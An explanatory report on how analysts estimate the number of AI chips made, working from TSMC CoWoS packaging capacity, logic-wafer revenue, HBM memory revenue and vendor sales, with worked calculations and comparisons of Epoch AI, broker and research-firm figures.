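# Estimating how many AI chips are made: wafer allocations, cost models and vendor revenue

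## What is counted when analysts count AI chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia sells the most. AMD sells a rival line, Google and Amazon design their own (the TPU and Trainium families), and Huawei and Cambricon design theirs in China. These companies report revenue but rarely report how many chips they make. Nvidia took in $96.22 billion in the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, including $89 billion from data centres, according to *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (Chen, 2026). That $89 billion covers networking gear as well as processors, and the processors sell at very different prices, so nobody outside the company can work out the number of chips from this figure alone.

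Many people outside the company want to know how many chips are made. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that maintains an open dataset of chip sales, regards the quantity of chips as a key factor in how much research AI developers can do and what they can train and deploy. Governments have narrower reasons, such as deciding on export licences. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, US policy allows a licence to export Nvidia's H200 to China only if the sale is shown not to reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. The rule gives no method for working that out. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a test under which a sale diverts chips if it draws down stock that US customers would otherwise have bought, or if it uses production capacity that would have made comparable or better chips for them. To apply this test, an official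 has to know roughly how many H200s are in stock and how much scarce capacity making another one would take.

### From wafer to data centre

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The wafer start is the moment the blank disc enters the factory. Over the following weeks or months a foundry, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, builds up the circuits in hundreds of steps. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* summarises the process as layering, patterning, etching and dicing. Testing the wafer and dicing it into dies, each a single piece of silicon, takes one to four weeks. One wafer gives a few dozen usable accelerator dies. Epoch AI puts the yield, the share of dies that work, at 50–85% for the most advanced processes, lower for larger dies.

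A working die needs fast memory beside it to become an accelerator. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, twelve high in Nvidia's recent products. TSMC joins the logic dies and memory stacks with a process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), which sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of wiring, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. The finished unit is called a package, and "one AI chip" normally means one package. I-Connect007 reported that when TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell wafers in Arizona in 2025, all its CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, so it still had to send the silicon there for packaging.

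The narrator of a film shown at Nvidia's October 2025 conference, transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), describes a single interposer wafer that holds 32 Blackwell dies and 128 HBM stacks. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) reports that a package taken from a server contained two GPU dies, each close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, and eight HBM stacks. The wafer in the film therefore carries 16 packages. Some of them will fail, and each failure also wastes the package's dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of packages survive in the older form of CoWoS, and somewhat fewer in the newer form that Blackwell requires.

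Epoch AI assumes, based on public industry sources, that an accelerator is sold about ten weeks (range 8–14) after its logic wafer is completed and about eight weeks (range 6–10) after packaging starts. The packages also have to go onto boards, into servers and into racks. This can happen after Nvidia has booked its revenue, since companies such as Dell and Supermicro appear to assemble most Nvidia servers, according to Epoch AI. The customer then takes delivery, installs the machines and switches them on, a stage for which Epoch AI assumes no standard length.

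### Dies or packages

At the same October conference, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had already shipped "6,000,000 of the Blackwells", compared with 4 million GPUs over the entire life of Hopper, the previous generation. Huang was counting GPU dies, as he acknowledged a few sentences later, and each Blackwell package contains two dies while each Hopper package contains one. Nvidia had therefore shipped 3 million Blackwell packages, fewer than the 4 million Hopper packages. (Epoch AI later used the 3 million figure to test its own estimates.) Sun (2025), in *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip*, reported the 6 million and 4 million figures without mentioning dies. A reader who multiplied 6 million by the speed of a complete Blackwell package would get twice the computing power that Nvidia had shipped.

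Nvidia's convention for counting GPUs has changed since spring 2025. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that Nvidia would count dies from its next generation, Rubin, onwards, so that a rack with 72 packages would be called NVL144. They joked that AMD could now claim 64 GPUs for a server with eight MI300X packages, because each package has eight compute dies. By 2026 Nvidia was calling the Rubin rack NVL72 again, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The name NVL144 passed to a different rack, which holds 144 GPU packages, as Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe in *Nvidia*. NVL576 changed from one rack of 144 packages with four dies each in the 2025 plan to eight racks of 72 packages each in the 2026 plan, which is four times as many packages. An analyst who converts announced racks into chips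 therefore has to check the date of the announcement.

### Chips made, sold and running

Unusually, Cambricon publishes both production and sales figures. According to Epoch AI, its 2025 annual report lists 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold across all its products. Both figures are correct, and they differ by 8% of output.

At Nvidia the gap has at times been much larger in absolute terms. Reuters reported that the company held around 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably meant to sell them to Chinese customers once exports were approved. Those chips had already used wafers, memory and packaging capacity, so they belong in any count based on TSMC's output, but a count based on Nvidia's revenue misses them. The same is true of Nvidia's unsold H20s, a weaker model made for China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 600,000–700,000 of them in inventory when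 the US restricted their export in April 2025.

Companies do not always make clear at which stage they are counting chips. Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or running, either by the end of December or by the day of the announcement. Epoch AI chose to read this as 1.4 million delivered by the end of 2025 and suggested that the ambiguity might add an error of about 10%. Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, but it worked from CoWoS wafer allocations, which come before delivery, so the two figures do not cover quite the same chips.

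Epoch AI tries to count chips when they are delivered and ready to install, though not necessarily online. It tracks ownership and use separately from sales. Its *Data on AI Chip Owners* records who has bought the hardware, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers the computing power that AI developers use. The owners and users differ because most leading developers rent their computing power.

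### Whose quarter

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2026 falls almost entirely in calendar 2025. Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs and whose revenue analysts use to estimate TPU numbers, has fiscal quarters that end about two months before calendar quarters. Epoch AI converts both companies' figures to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal period. When sales are rising, this assumption places slightly too many chips early in the period and slightly too few late in it.

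Production lags move more chips from one year's count to another's than accounting does. Epoch AI's working figures for Trainium2 are 210,000, 250,000, 290,000 and 335,000 chips in the four quarters of 2025, a total of 1,085,000, and a projected 390,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that two-thirds of the chips shipped in any quarter entered packaging the quarter before. On that assumption, about 1,205,000 Trainium2 chips entered packaging during 2025, 11% more than Amazon received. Both totals are valid, because when output is growing, a count taken early in production exceeds one taken at a later stage for the same twelve months. Faster growth widens the gap.

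### Who makes the estimates

Brokers estimate chip volumes for investors. JP Morgan counts CoWoS wafers by customer, and Morgan Stanley has converted such counts into the number of chips of each model. Their totals reach the public through the press and other analysts, but the calculations behind them mostly stay private, which makes it hard to explain why two estimates disagree. JP Morgan estimated that Broadcom used 96,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while Epoch AI estimated 81,000 wafers for Google's TPUs. Epoch AI could only guess at the reason for the difference, which may be that JP Morgan's figure includes chips that Broadcom supplies to Meta.

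Research firms sell these numbers. SemiAnalysis, which publishes the two newsletters by Patel and colleagues, makes the first part of many articles free, puts the rest behind a paywall and keeps its most detailed figures in a product called the Accelerator Model. TrendForce's estimates include each designer's share of the world's HBM (68% by value for Nvidia in 2025). DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts 25.951 million units for 2027 in its open abstract, including 9.096 million from Nvidia and 8.009 million from Google. Charts in the full report break the total down by vendor, manufacturing process and packaging type. The total's five significant figures are spreadsheet output and not a sign of precision, since 2027 has not begun.

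Epoch AI publishes its data, its reasoning and much of its code. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes public data on AI hardware as "fragmented and incomplete", which is why Epoch AI started its sales dataset. It gives 90% intervals where it can, and the top of most intervals is about twice the bottom. It also converts its counts into H100-equivalents, a common unit of computing capacity. Its estimates are not fully open, though, because many of the prices, yields and capacities behind them come from the same brokers and research firms. Its figures for total CoWoS capacity rest largely on SemiWiki, an industry website, and it also cites SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of CoWoS demand to support its own. The two sets of estimates match closely (8% against 8.6% for AMD, 13% for Google in both), but they are not fully independent.

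Academics and governments also produce estimates, and governments usually do so for a particular purpose. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend accelerators at 200,000, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain, in which case the two figures measure different things.

### The division behind the estimates

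When a company has not disclosed a count, analysts make most of these estimates by dividing the total amount of some input by the amount used per chip. The input can be wafers, memory or money.

A Blackwell package takes up one-sixteenth of a CoWoS packaging wafer, so 1,000 wafers give 16,000 packages, or 15,200 if 5% fail. Analysts can estimate chip numbers from memory supply in the same way, but the result depends heavily on the product mix, which is each model's share of output. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM and its H200 carries 141, so the memory needed for one million B300s would equip about two million H200s.

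To convert revenue into a number of chips, analysts divide it by the average selling price. Epoch AI puts the price of a B200, as sold in Nvidia's usual rack systems, at $33,000 to $42,000, so a billion dollars of revenue from that chip means about 24,000 to 30,000 units. For unsold stock, analysts divide by the production cost instead, because companies record inventory at what it cost to make. They estimate that cost with a cost model, which adds up the logic, memory, packaging and other parts of one chip. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make, against a 2025 selling price of at least $22,000. Dividing the value of Nvidia's H200 inventory by the selling price would therefore miss more than five-sixths of the chips in it.

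Every chip needs all its inputs, so the scarcest one, called the binding input, limits how many chips the industry can make. An estimate based on a more plentiful input will be too high. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 10% of its advanced logic wafers, with much of the rest going to customers such as Apple. Dividing TSMC's total supply of advanced logic wafers by the amount in one accelerator would overstate the four companies' output about tenfold.

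## Estimates from advanced packaging capacity

Since 2023, outside estimates of accelerator output have usually started from CoWoS packaging capacity, because it was scarce and nearly every high-end accelerator needed it. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, July 2023) set out the reasoning. All advanced accelerators used HBM, which needs shorter and denser connections to the logic die than a circuit board can provide. CoWoS provides them, and no rival process ran in high volume. The only exception it named was Baidu, which had some accelerators on Samsung's equivalent process.

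Logic wafers were easy to get that year because demand for PC chips had slumped and TSMC's 5-nanometre lines were running below 70% of capacity. Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC held them in a die bank, a store of nearly finished wafers, until the packaging lines could take them. A count of H100 logic wafers that summer would therefore have included chips still waiting to be packaged.

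AI products also used most of the CoWoS capacity, so analysts had little non-AI production to subtract. On its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2024, TSMC described CoWoS as "all AI focused". This remark supported the calculation in *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), a commentary in the energy journal *Joule* that estimated chip counts from packaging capacity.

The formula has three inputs:

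accelerators = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

At 16 packages per wafer and a yield of 95%, 100,000 wafers produce 1.52 million chips. At 14 packages per wafer, they produce 1.33 million. Raising the yield to 98% would add only 48,000 chips to the first figure, so yield affects the estimate much less than the number of packages per wafer. Sources also differ least on yield. De Vries-Gao cites an estimate of over 99% for the older form of CoWoS, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, put TSMC's yields above 98% in May 2026. The exception is 2024, when low yields in the newer form held back Blackwell.

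Epoch AI applies the formula in reverse, adding unsold stock to chip sales and dividing by packages per wafer and yield to estimate how many wafers each company used. Its results are a useful check on the brokers' figures because the brokers start from the factories.

### Wafers per month

TSMC tells investors how fast its CoWoS capacity is growing, but not how many wafers it can process. In late 2024 it said that capacity had more than doubled within a year. 卜's *AI算力瓶颈松动？*, a Chinese news article that cites Reuters, reports that in May 2026 TSMC forecast growth of over 80% a year between 2022 and 2027. Growth of 80% a year multiplies capacity by about 19 in five years. To estimate wafer counts from these rates, an outsider still needs the starting capacity, and a 20% error in that figure produces a 20% error in every later estimate.

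Analysts estimate packaging capacity through supply-chain checks, in which they ask equipment makers, packaging firms and other suppliers what they are delivering and to whom. De Vries-Gao warns that the resulting estimates may be biased. Morgan Stanley's reports carry a notice that the bank seeks business from the companies it covers.

For TSMC's capacity at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI uses the ranges in the table below. Its range for the end of 2026, 90,000–110,000 wafers a month, now looks too low. Morgan Stanley's figure in May was 120,000, TrendForce's range in June was 120,000–140,000, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 130,000 in September, citing the Taiwanese outlet TechNews. (DIGITIMES had earlier forecast 88,000.)

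| Year | TSMC capacity at year-end (wafers a month) | Wafers in the year, assuming steady growth | Year-end capacity × 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 312,000 | 450,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 645,000 | 840,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,560,000 |

The last two columns, which use the middle of each range, show that multiplying a year-end figure by 12 overstates the year's total when capacity is growing. TSMC's capacity rose from about 37,500 wafers a month at the start of 2025 to about 70,000 at the end. The average was 53,750, which gives 645,000 wafers for the year. Multiplying the December figure by 12 gives a total 30% too high, because it counts lines that opened in the autumn as if they had run since January. For 2024, when capacity grew faster, the error is 44%.

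Epoch AI interpolates monthly capacity between year-ends in this way. Its estimate that Nvidia's 377,000 wafers made up 58.5% of the 2025 supply implies a total of about 644,000. This method also assumes that capacity grew linearly through the year. If most of the new equipment arrived late in the year, the true total was lower.

### Packages per wafer

The number of packages on a wafer depends on the size of the interposer. An H100 has one logic die of 814 mm² and six positions for memory. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 millimetres for each memory stack, so the logic die and memory cover about 1,540 mm², excluding the gaps between them. This fits an interposer of about 1,700 mm². Casas reported that TSMC developed an interposer of that size with Broadcom to hold up to six stacks.

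Blackwell's package is much larger. Its two logic dies (850 mm² each, according to Morgan Stanley) and eight memory stacks cover about 2,670 mm². Shilov (2024), in *TSMC Readies 8x Reticle Super Carrier Interposer For Next-Gen Chips*, reports that the largest interposer TSMC could then make was 2,831 mm² and lists Nvidia's B200 among the designs that reach this limit.

Dividing the area of a 300-millimetre wafer by these sizes gives about 42 and 25 packages, but both figures are too high because rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a disc. Drawing the layout gives a better estimate. This layout assumes square interposers and an unusable margin of 3 millimetres around the wafer's edge. A Hopper-class interposer is then 41.2 millimetres on each side, and 29 fit on the wafer, in a five-by-five block with one more on each of its four sides. A Blackwell-class interposer is 53.2 millimetres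 on each side, and 16 fit, in two rows of five across the middle with a row of three above and another below.

De Vries-Gao also uses 29 per wafer for Hopper, and the wafer in Nvidia's film holds 16. Morgan Stanley uses lower figures, 27 for the H200 and 14 for Blackwell's B300, and does not say why. They may be lower because real interposers are not perfectly square and the saw needs some room between them. The bank may also have already allowed for failed packages, in which case an analyst who multiplies its 14 by a yield of 95% subtracts the failures twice.

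Interposers are still growing, so the same capacity makes fewer packages with each generation. TSMC planned interposers of up to 4,719 mm² for 2026, according to Shilov. Nine squares of that size fit on a wafer, and Morgan Stanley assumes eight Rubin packages per wafer. On that assumption, a line that switches from B300 to Rubin makes 43% fewer packages from the same number of wafers.

### From an allocation to a chip count

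Brokers also estimate how many wafers each customer receives. Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain*, published Morgan Stanley's allocation in May 2026. It covers TSMC and other packaging companies, in thousands of wafers:

| Customer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 200 | 425 | 875 |
| Broadcom (mainly Google's TPUs) | 68 | 85 | 290 |
| AMD | 40 | 60 | 130 |
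| Amazon (through Annapurna and Alchip) | 16 | 65 | 88 |
| MediaTek (Google's TPUs) | – | – | 40 |
| Others | 46 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | 370 | 690 | 1,479 |

The sources agree fairly well on past years. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2024 total at 187,000 wafers, JP Morgan at 192,000 and Morgan Stanley at 200,000. Their figures for AMD in 2025 are 55,000, 52,000 and 60,000, respectively. The forecasts for 2026 differ more. UBS expected Nvidia to need 678,000 wafers (Zuhair, *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*), while DIGITIMES reported bookings of 800,000–850,000 (Zuhair, *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*). By July Morgan Stanley had cut its figure from 875,000 to 780,000 (Wallstreetcn, *谁在抢CoWoS？*, "Who is grabbing CoWoS?").

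The May report gives enough detail to turn Nvidia's 875,000 wafers into chips. Some of them have to come off first. Chan and colleagues assign 90,000 wafers to Vera, a general-purpose server processor (CPU), and 60,000 to a line labelled "Spectrum/CPX", for which they give no chip count. Spectrum is Nvidia's family of network switches. That leaves 725,000 wafers for the main accelerators:

- 390,000 wafers for the B300, at 14 packages each, give 5.46 million.
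- 260,000 wafers for Rubin, at 8 packages each, give 2.08 million.
- 75,000 wafers for the H200, at 27 packages each, give 2.03 million.

The total is about 9.6 million packages, or 9.1 million if 5% fail and the bank has not already allowed for failures. Applying the B300's figure of 14 packages per wafer to all 875,000 wafers would give 12.25 million, or 28% more.

The deduction for AMD is larger. Only 75,000 of its 130,000 wafers are for Instinct accelerators, which yield 770,000 packages. Most of the rest are for Venice, a server CPU. The report's total of 21.2 million chips from all companies also includes 2.07 million Vera CPUs and 2.8 million chips that the bank does not itemise. The accelerators it lists add up to 16.3 million.

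The table's breakdown of Nvidia's wafers by packaging company adds up to 845,000, which is 30,000 short of the stated total. The B300 and Rubin wafers match in both places, so the discrepancy must be in the wafers for H200s, CPUs and switches. If all the missing wafers were for H200s, they would carry about 800,000 chips.

### De Vries-Gao's calculation

De Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, wanted to know how much electricity AI hardware uses. Technology companies do not report this, so he first estimated how many chips Nvidia and AMD had made.

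He began with analysts' estimates of TSMC's total CoWoS capacity, which were 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. This 2.6-fold increase is consistent with TSMC's statement that capacity had more than doubled, but the increase would be the same if both estimates were too low by the same proportion. He then applied analysts' estimates of each company's share, which were 44% in 2023 and 48% in 2024 for Nvidia, and 8% and 10% for AMD.

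He had to make assumptions to divide the wafers among products. For 2023, he split Nvidia's wafers equally between Hopper and the previous generation, Ampere. For 2024, he gave Blackwell 43,000 wafers, the highest analyst estimate of what it needed, and gave Hopper the rest. He assumed all of AMD's wafers went to the MI200 series in 2023 and to the MI300 series in 2024. For every chip except Blackwell, he also assumed that no packages failed.

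| Chip | Wafers | Packages per wafer | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere, 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 774,000 |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2023 | 27,642 | 29 | 802,000 |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2024 | 115,059 | 29 | 3,337,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 301,000 |
| AMD MI200 series, 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 167,000 |
| AMD MI300 series, 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 393,000 |

The equal split between Ampere and Hopper looks arbitrary, but it hardly affects the number of chips, because a wafer holds nearly the same number of each. Assigning every wafer to Hopper would raise Nvidia's total for 2023 by less than 2%. The split has a much larger effect on estimates of computing power or electricity use, since a Hopper chip is faster and draws up to 700 watts, compared with up to 400 for an Ampere chip.

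De Vries-Gao deliberately underestimated the number of Blackwell packages per wafer at seven, half the 14 that Morgan Stanley's analysts had suggested. He thought their figure implied that Blackwell's packaging worked as well as Hopper's, at a time when low yields were delaying Blackwell. By the geometry above, seven good packages out of 16 would be a yield of 44%. According to Epoch AI, a change to the chip's design masks had solved the yield problem by late 2024, so seven is probably too low for the last wafers of that year. Using 14 throughout would add 301,000 chips, about 5% of his total for the two companies.

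Nvidia's share of the wafers has a much larger effect. De Vries-Gao's figure for 2024 is about 158,000 wafers, well below the 187,000–200,000 estimated by Epoch AI, JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley. Using JP Morgan's 192,000 and changing nothing else would add almost a million Hopper chips to his count. His method is easy to follow and correct, but the result depends mainly on a percentage he had to take from analysts.

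He did not convert the remaining 43% of TSMC's capacity into chips. Much of it went to Google's TPUs, whose dimensions Google had not disclosed. Morgan Stanley and Epoch AI now fill this gap with their own estimates.

### Idle lines and other packaging routes

The formula assumes that TSMC fills its packaging lines. It seems to have come close in the fourth quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% and 99% of the supply. In the remaining quarters of 2025 they used 83–86%. Other customers, idle lines and errors in the estimates may each account for some of the gap, and Epoch AI does not try to separate them. For all of 2025 the gap was about 13% of the supply, or 84,000 wafers, enough for nearly 1.3 million Blackwell packages.

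Idle lines are probably a smaller problem for 2026. Morgan Stanley's allocations add up to about 94% of the year's capacity, assuming that capacity at TSMC and the other packaging companies rises in a straight line between the bank's year-end figures. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the company's CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). CoWoS was still in short supply in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*), and by late October TSMC was considering a price rise of up to 20% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Packaging may still not be the scarcest input, since memory and logic wafers may be in even shorter supply.

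Figures for total CoWoS capacity also combine three variants. CoWoS-S, the original, uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with cheaper organic wiring, which cannot carry as many connections. CoWoS-L is also mostly organic, but has small silicon bridges where the dies need dense connections. Nvidia needed CoWoS-L for Blackwell because silicon interposers are only about 0.1 millimetres thick and can crack as they get larger, which sharply reduces yields, according to SemiAnalysis.

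TSMC can convert lines from one CoWoS variant to another. Nvidia's Jensen Huang described converting CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*, and Wccftech reported Morgan Stanley's finding that AMD and Broadcom had given up CoWoS-S capacity that Nvidia could convert. Until a line is converted, its spare CoWoS-S capacity can't be used to package Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI cites industry reports that in mid-2025 stocks built up in CoWoS-S while CoWoS-L was still short.

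The variants can help an analyst separate accelerators from other products. In Morgan Stanley's May figures, all of Nvidia's CoWoS-L wafers are for the B300 and Rubin, while Wallstreetcn associates CoWoS-R with the Vera CPU and CoWoS-S with switches. The same rule fails for other companies. De Vries-Gao left out CoWoS-R because no common accelerator used it, which did no harm in a count of Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Morgan Stanley, however, places Amazon's Trainium on CoWoS-R, with 60,000 wafers in 2025. (Epoch AI lists Trainium under CoWoS-S, so the sources disagree even about which process the chip uses.)

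A growing share of CoWoS-type packaging is done outside TSMC. Amkor and ASE, two companies that package chips for others, do this work, and AsiaAI.FYI also lists the Taiwanese foundry UMC. Morgan Stanley puts the capacity outside TSMC at 23,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 50,000 a year later. It forecasts that these companies will handle about 275,000 wafers in 2026, or 19% of the total. A count based on TSMC alone misses these wafers, though many carry CPUs and would have to be excluded from an AI chip estimate anyway.

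Adding the companies' capacities together can cause the opposite error. According to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025), TSMC plans to join dies to interposers at a future plant in Arizona and will probably leave the last step, mounting the joined parts on substrates, to Amkor. An analyst who adds both companies' capacities would count the same wafers twice.

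Counts based on CoWoS wafers omit accelerators packaged with Intel's EMIB, which uses small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of an interposer. Wallstreetcn reports that Intel has won orders for Google's next TPU and that Nvidia plans to use EMIB in Feynman, the generation after Rubin. These are future chips, so the effect on counts up to 2025 is negligible.

TSMC is also developing a successor to CoWoS that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers, and volume production could reportedly begin in 2028 or 2029. Analysts will then have to count panels as well as wafers and recalculate how many packages fit on each.

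## Estimates from logic wafers and memory supply

Estimates from logic wafers and memory start from revenue that companies report, which is a firmer basis than the analysts' estimates behind packaging-based counts. TSMC reports its revenue by manufacturing process every quarter, and SK Hynix and Micron, two of the three companies that make HBM, give partial figures for their HBM sales. Analysts divide this revenue by a price per wafer or gigabyte to get the number sold.

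### Wafers from TSMC's revenue

TSMC names its processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. It makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips on its 5 nm family, which includes versions it markets as 4 nm. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 use 3 nm.

For the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $33.73 billion and said that 3 nm accounted for 28% of its wafer revenue and 5 nm for 35%. Wafer revenue excludes income from other work, such as packaging. Epoch AI estimates revenue from 3 nm wafers at $8.01 billion, which implies total wafer revenue of about $28.6 billion, or 85% of the company's revenue. Taking 28% of the full $33.73 billion instead would give $9.44 billion and overcount the wafers by 18%.

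Epoch AI assumes that a 3 nm wafer sells for $20,000, so $8.01 billion pays for about 400,000 wafers. Its range for the price runs from $17,000 to $22,000, which gives anything from 471,000 wafers down to 364,000. SemiAnalysis put the figure at 385,000. Its counts were lower in the other quarters of 2025 too:

| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Wafers, Epoch AI | Wafers, SemiAnalysis | Price at which they would agree |
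|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Over the year, Epoch AI's total is 8% higher than SemiAnalysis's, which is a small gap by the standards of this field. Epoch AI suspects the gap comes from using a fixed price, since TSMC charges customers different amounts and sells several versions of 3 nm. The prices in the last column, calculated by dividing the revenue by SemiAnalysis's counts, mostly support this explanation. Two of the four fall inside Epoch AI's range, and the other two are slightly above it.

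The method also works for 2026, up to a point. In the second quarter, 3 nm brought in 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue (TSMC, 2026), and the company's total revenue was about $40.2 billion. If wafers again made up 85% of the total, TSMC sold about 510,000 wafers at 3 nm, or 170,000 a month. *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reported in June that output had reached up to 175,000 a month, very close to this estimate.

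Revenue then rose to $46.7 billion in the third quarter and the 3 nm share to 33%, as 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* ("TSMC's earnings call"). At $20,000 a wafer, this comes to about 650,000 wafers, or nearly 220,000 a month, 25% more than in June. Some of the increase in output is probably real, because TSMC has been converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. But if output had stayed at 175,000 wafers a month, an average price of about $24,900 would have brought in the same revenue. Without a second source for either the price or the volume, an outsider can't tell how much of the rise in revenue came from each.

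### From wafers to Blackwells

To convert logic wafers into finished chips, an analyst needs four more numbers:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Blackwell's dies are close to the lithography limit of 26 by 33 millimetres. A grid of 64 such dies fits on a wafer with a 3-millimetre margin around the edge. Epoch AI gives a range of 50–85% for the yield, and 65% is a reasonable guess for dies this large.

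On these assumptions, 1,000 wafers carry 64,000 dies, of which 41,600 work. Each package takes two dies, so the working dies fill 20,800 packages, and 19,760 of those survive if packaging yield is 95%. One logic wafer therefore supplies about 20 Blackwells, with a range of 15 to 26 across the yield range.

Epoch AI's revenue figures imply that TSMC sold 1.59 million wafers from its 5 nm family in the first three quarters of 2025. At 20 Blackwells per wafer, that would be enough for more than 31 million, but Nvidia had shipped only about 3 million by October. Even with a die yield of 50%, the wafers could have supplied 24 million, eight times what Nvidia shipped. This upper limit is correctly calculated but almost useless for estimating Nvidia's output, because 3 million Blackwells needed only about 150,000 wafers and TSMC sold most of the rest to other customers or for other chips.

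An analyst could lower the ceiling with an estimate of Nvidia's share of the wafers. Epoch AI publishes one, 7.4% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm supply in 2025, but it derived this share from its estimates of Nvidia's chip sales and inventory, so using it to count Nvidia's chips would be circular. Brokers' packaging allocations avoid this problem to the extent that they come from suppliers and not from Nvidia's revenue.

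### Gigabytes from memory makers' revenue

HBM suppliers do not consistently report their HBM revenue separately. Epoch AI gets around this by taking the supplier with the most informative disclosures in a given quarter and scaling up:

HBM market = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's market share

SK Hynix said that HBM made up about 30% of its revenue from DRAM (the wider class of memory chips to which HBM belongs) in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Epoch AI estimates the size of the whole HBM market by multiplying that percentage by SK Hynix's DRAM revenue, then dividing by the company's share of the HBM market as estimated by Counterpoint Research, a market research firm. Micron disclosed HBM revenue of nearly $2 billion for the last quarter of its 2025 fiscal year. The whole market was worth about $10 billion that quarter if Micron's share was 20%, or about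 $8 billion if it was 25%. An error of a few percentage points in a small supplier's share can therefore change the estimate substantially.

The annual totals are more certain. Micron put the whole market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025.

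The rest of the calculation resembles the one for wafers:

chips = HBM market × packaging yield ÷ (gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte)

The table below applies it to the $35 billion market of 2025, as if the whole industry had made only one model of chip. It assumes a price of $15 a gigabyte, the top of Epoch AI's range for HBM2e, an older generation. The last column does the same for TSMC's 645,000 CoWoS wafers. All the estimates assume a packaging yield of 95%.

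| Chip | HBM per chip | Cost of its HBM | Most chips from the memory | Most chips from the packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | $1,200 | 27.7 million | 17.8 million |
| H200 | 141 GB | $2,115 | 15.7 million | 17.8 million |
| B200 | 192 GB | $2,880 | 11.5 million | 9.8 million |
| B300 | 288 GB | $4,320 | 7.7 million | 9.8 million |

The B200 and B300 take up the same area on a packaging wafer, but the B300 has 50% more memory, so a given supply of memory can equip a third fewer chips. In this example, switching from the B200 to the B300 is enough to make memory the scarcer input. Nvidia made roughly this switch during 2025, and by the fourth quarter the B300 had risen to 63% of its unit sales.

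The price of memory matters as much as the amount. At $12 a gigabyte, the ceiling for the B300 rises to 9.6 million, almost equal to the ceiling set by packaging. Using a single price for the whole market leaves out two facts: suppliers charge different prices for different generations of HBM, and the generations are not interchangeable. HBM2e sold to a Chinese chip designer, for example, could not have gone into a B300.

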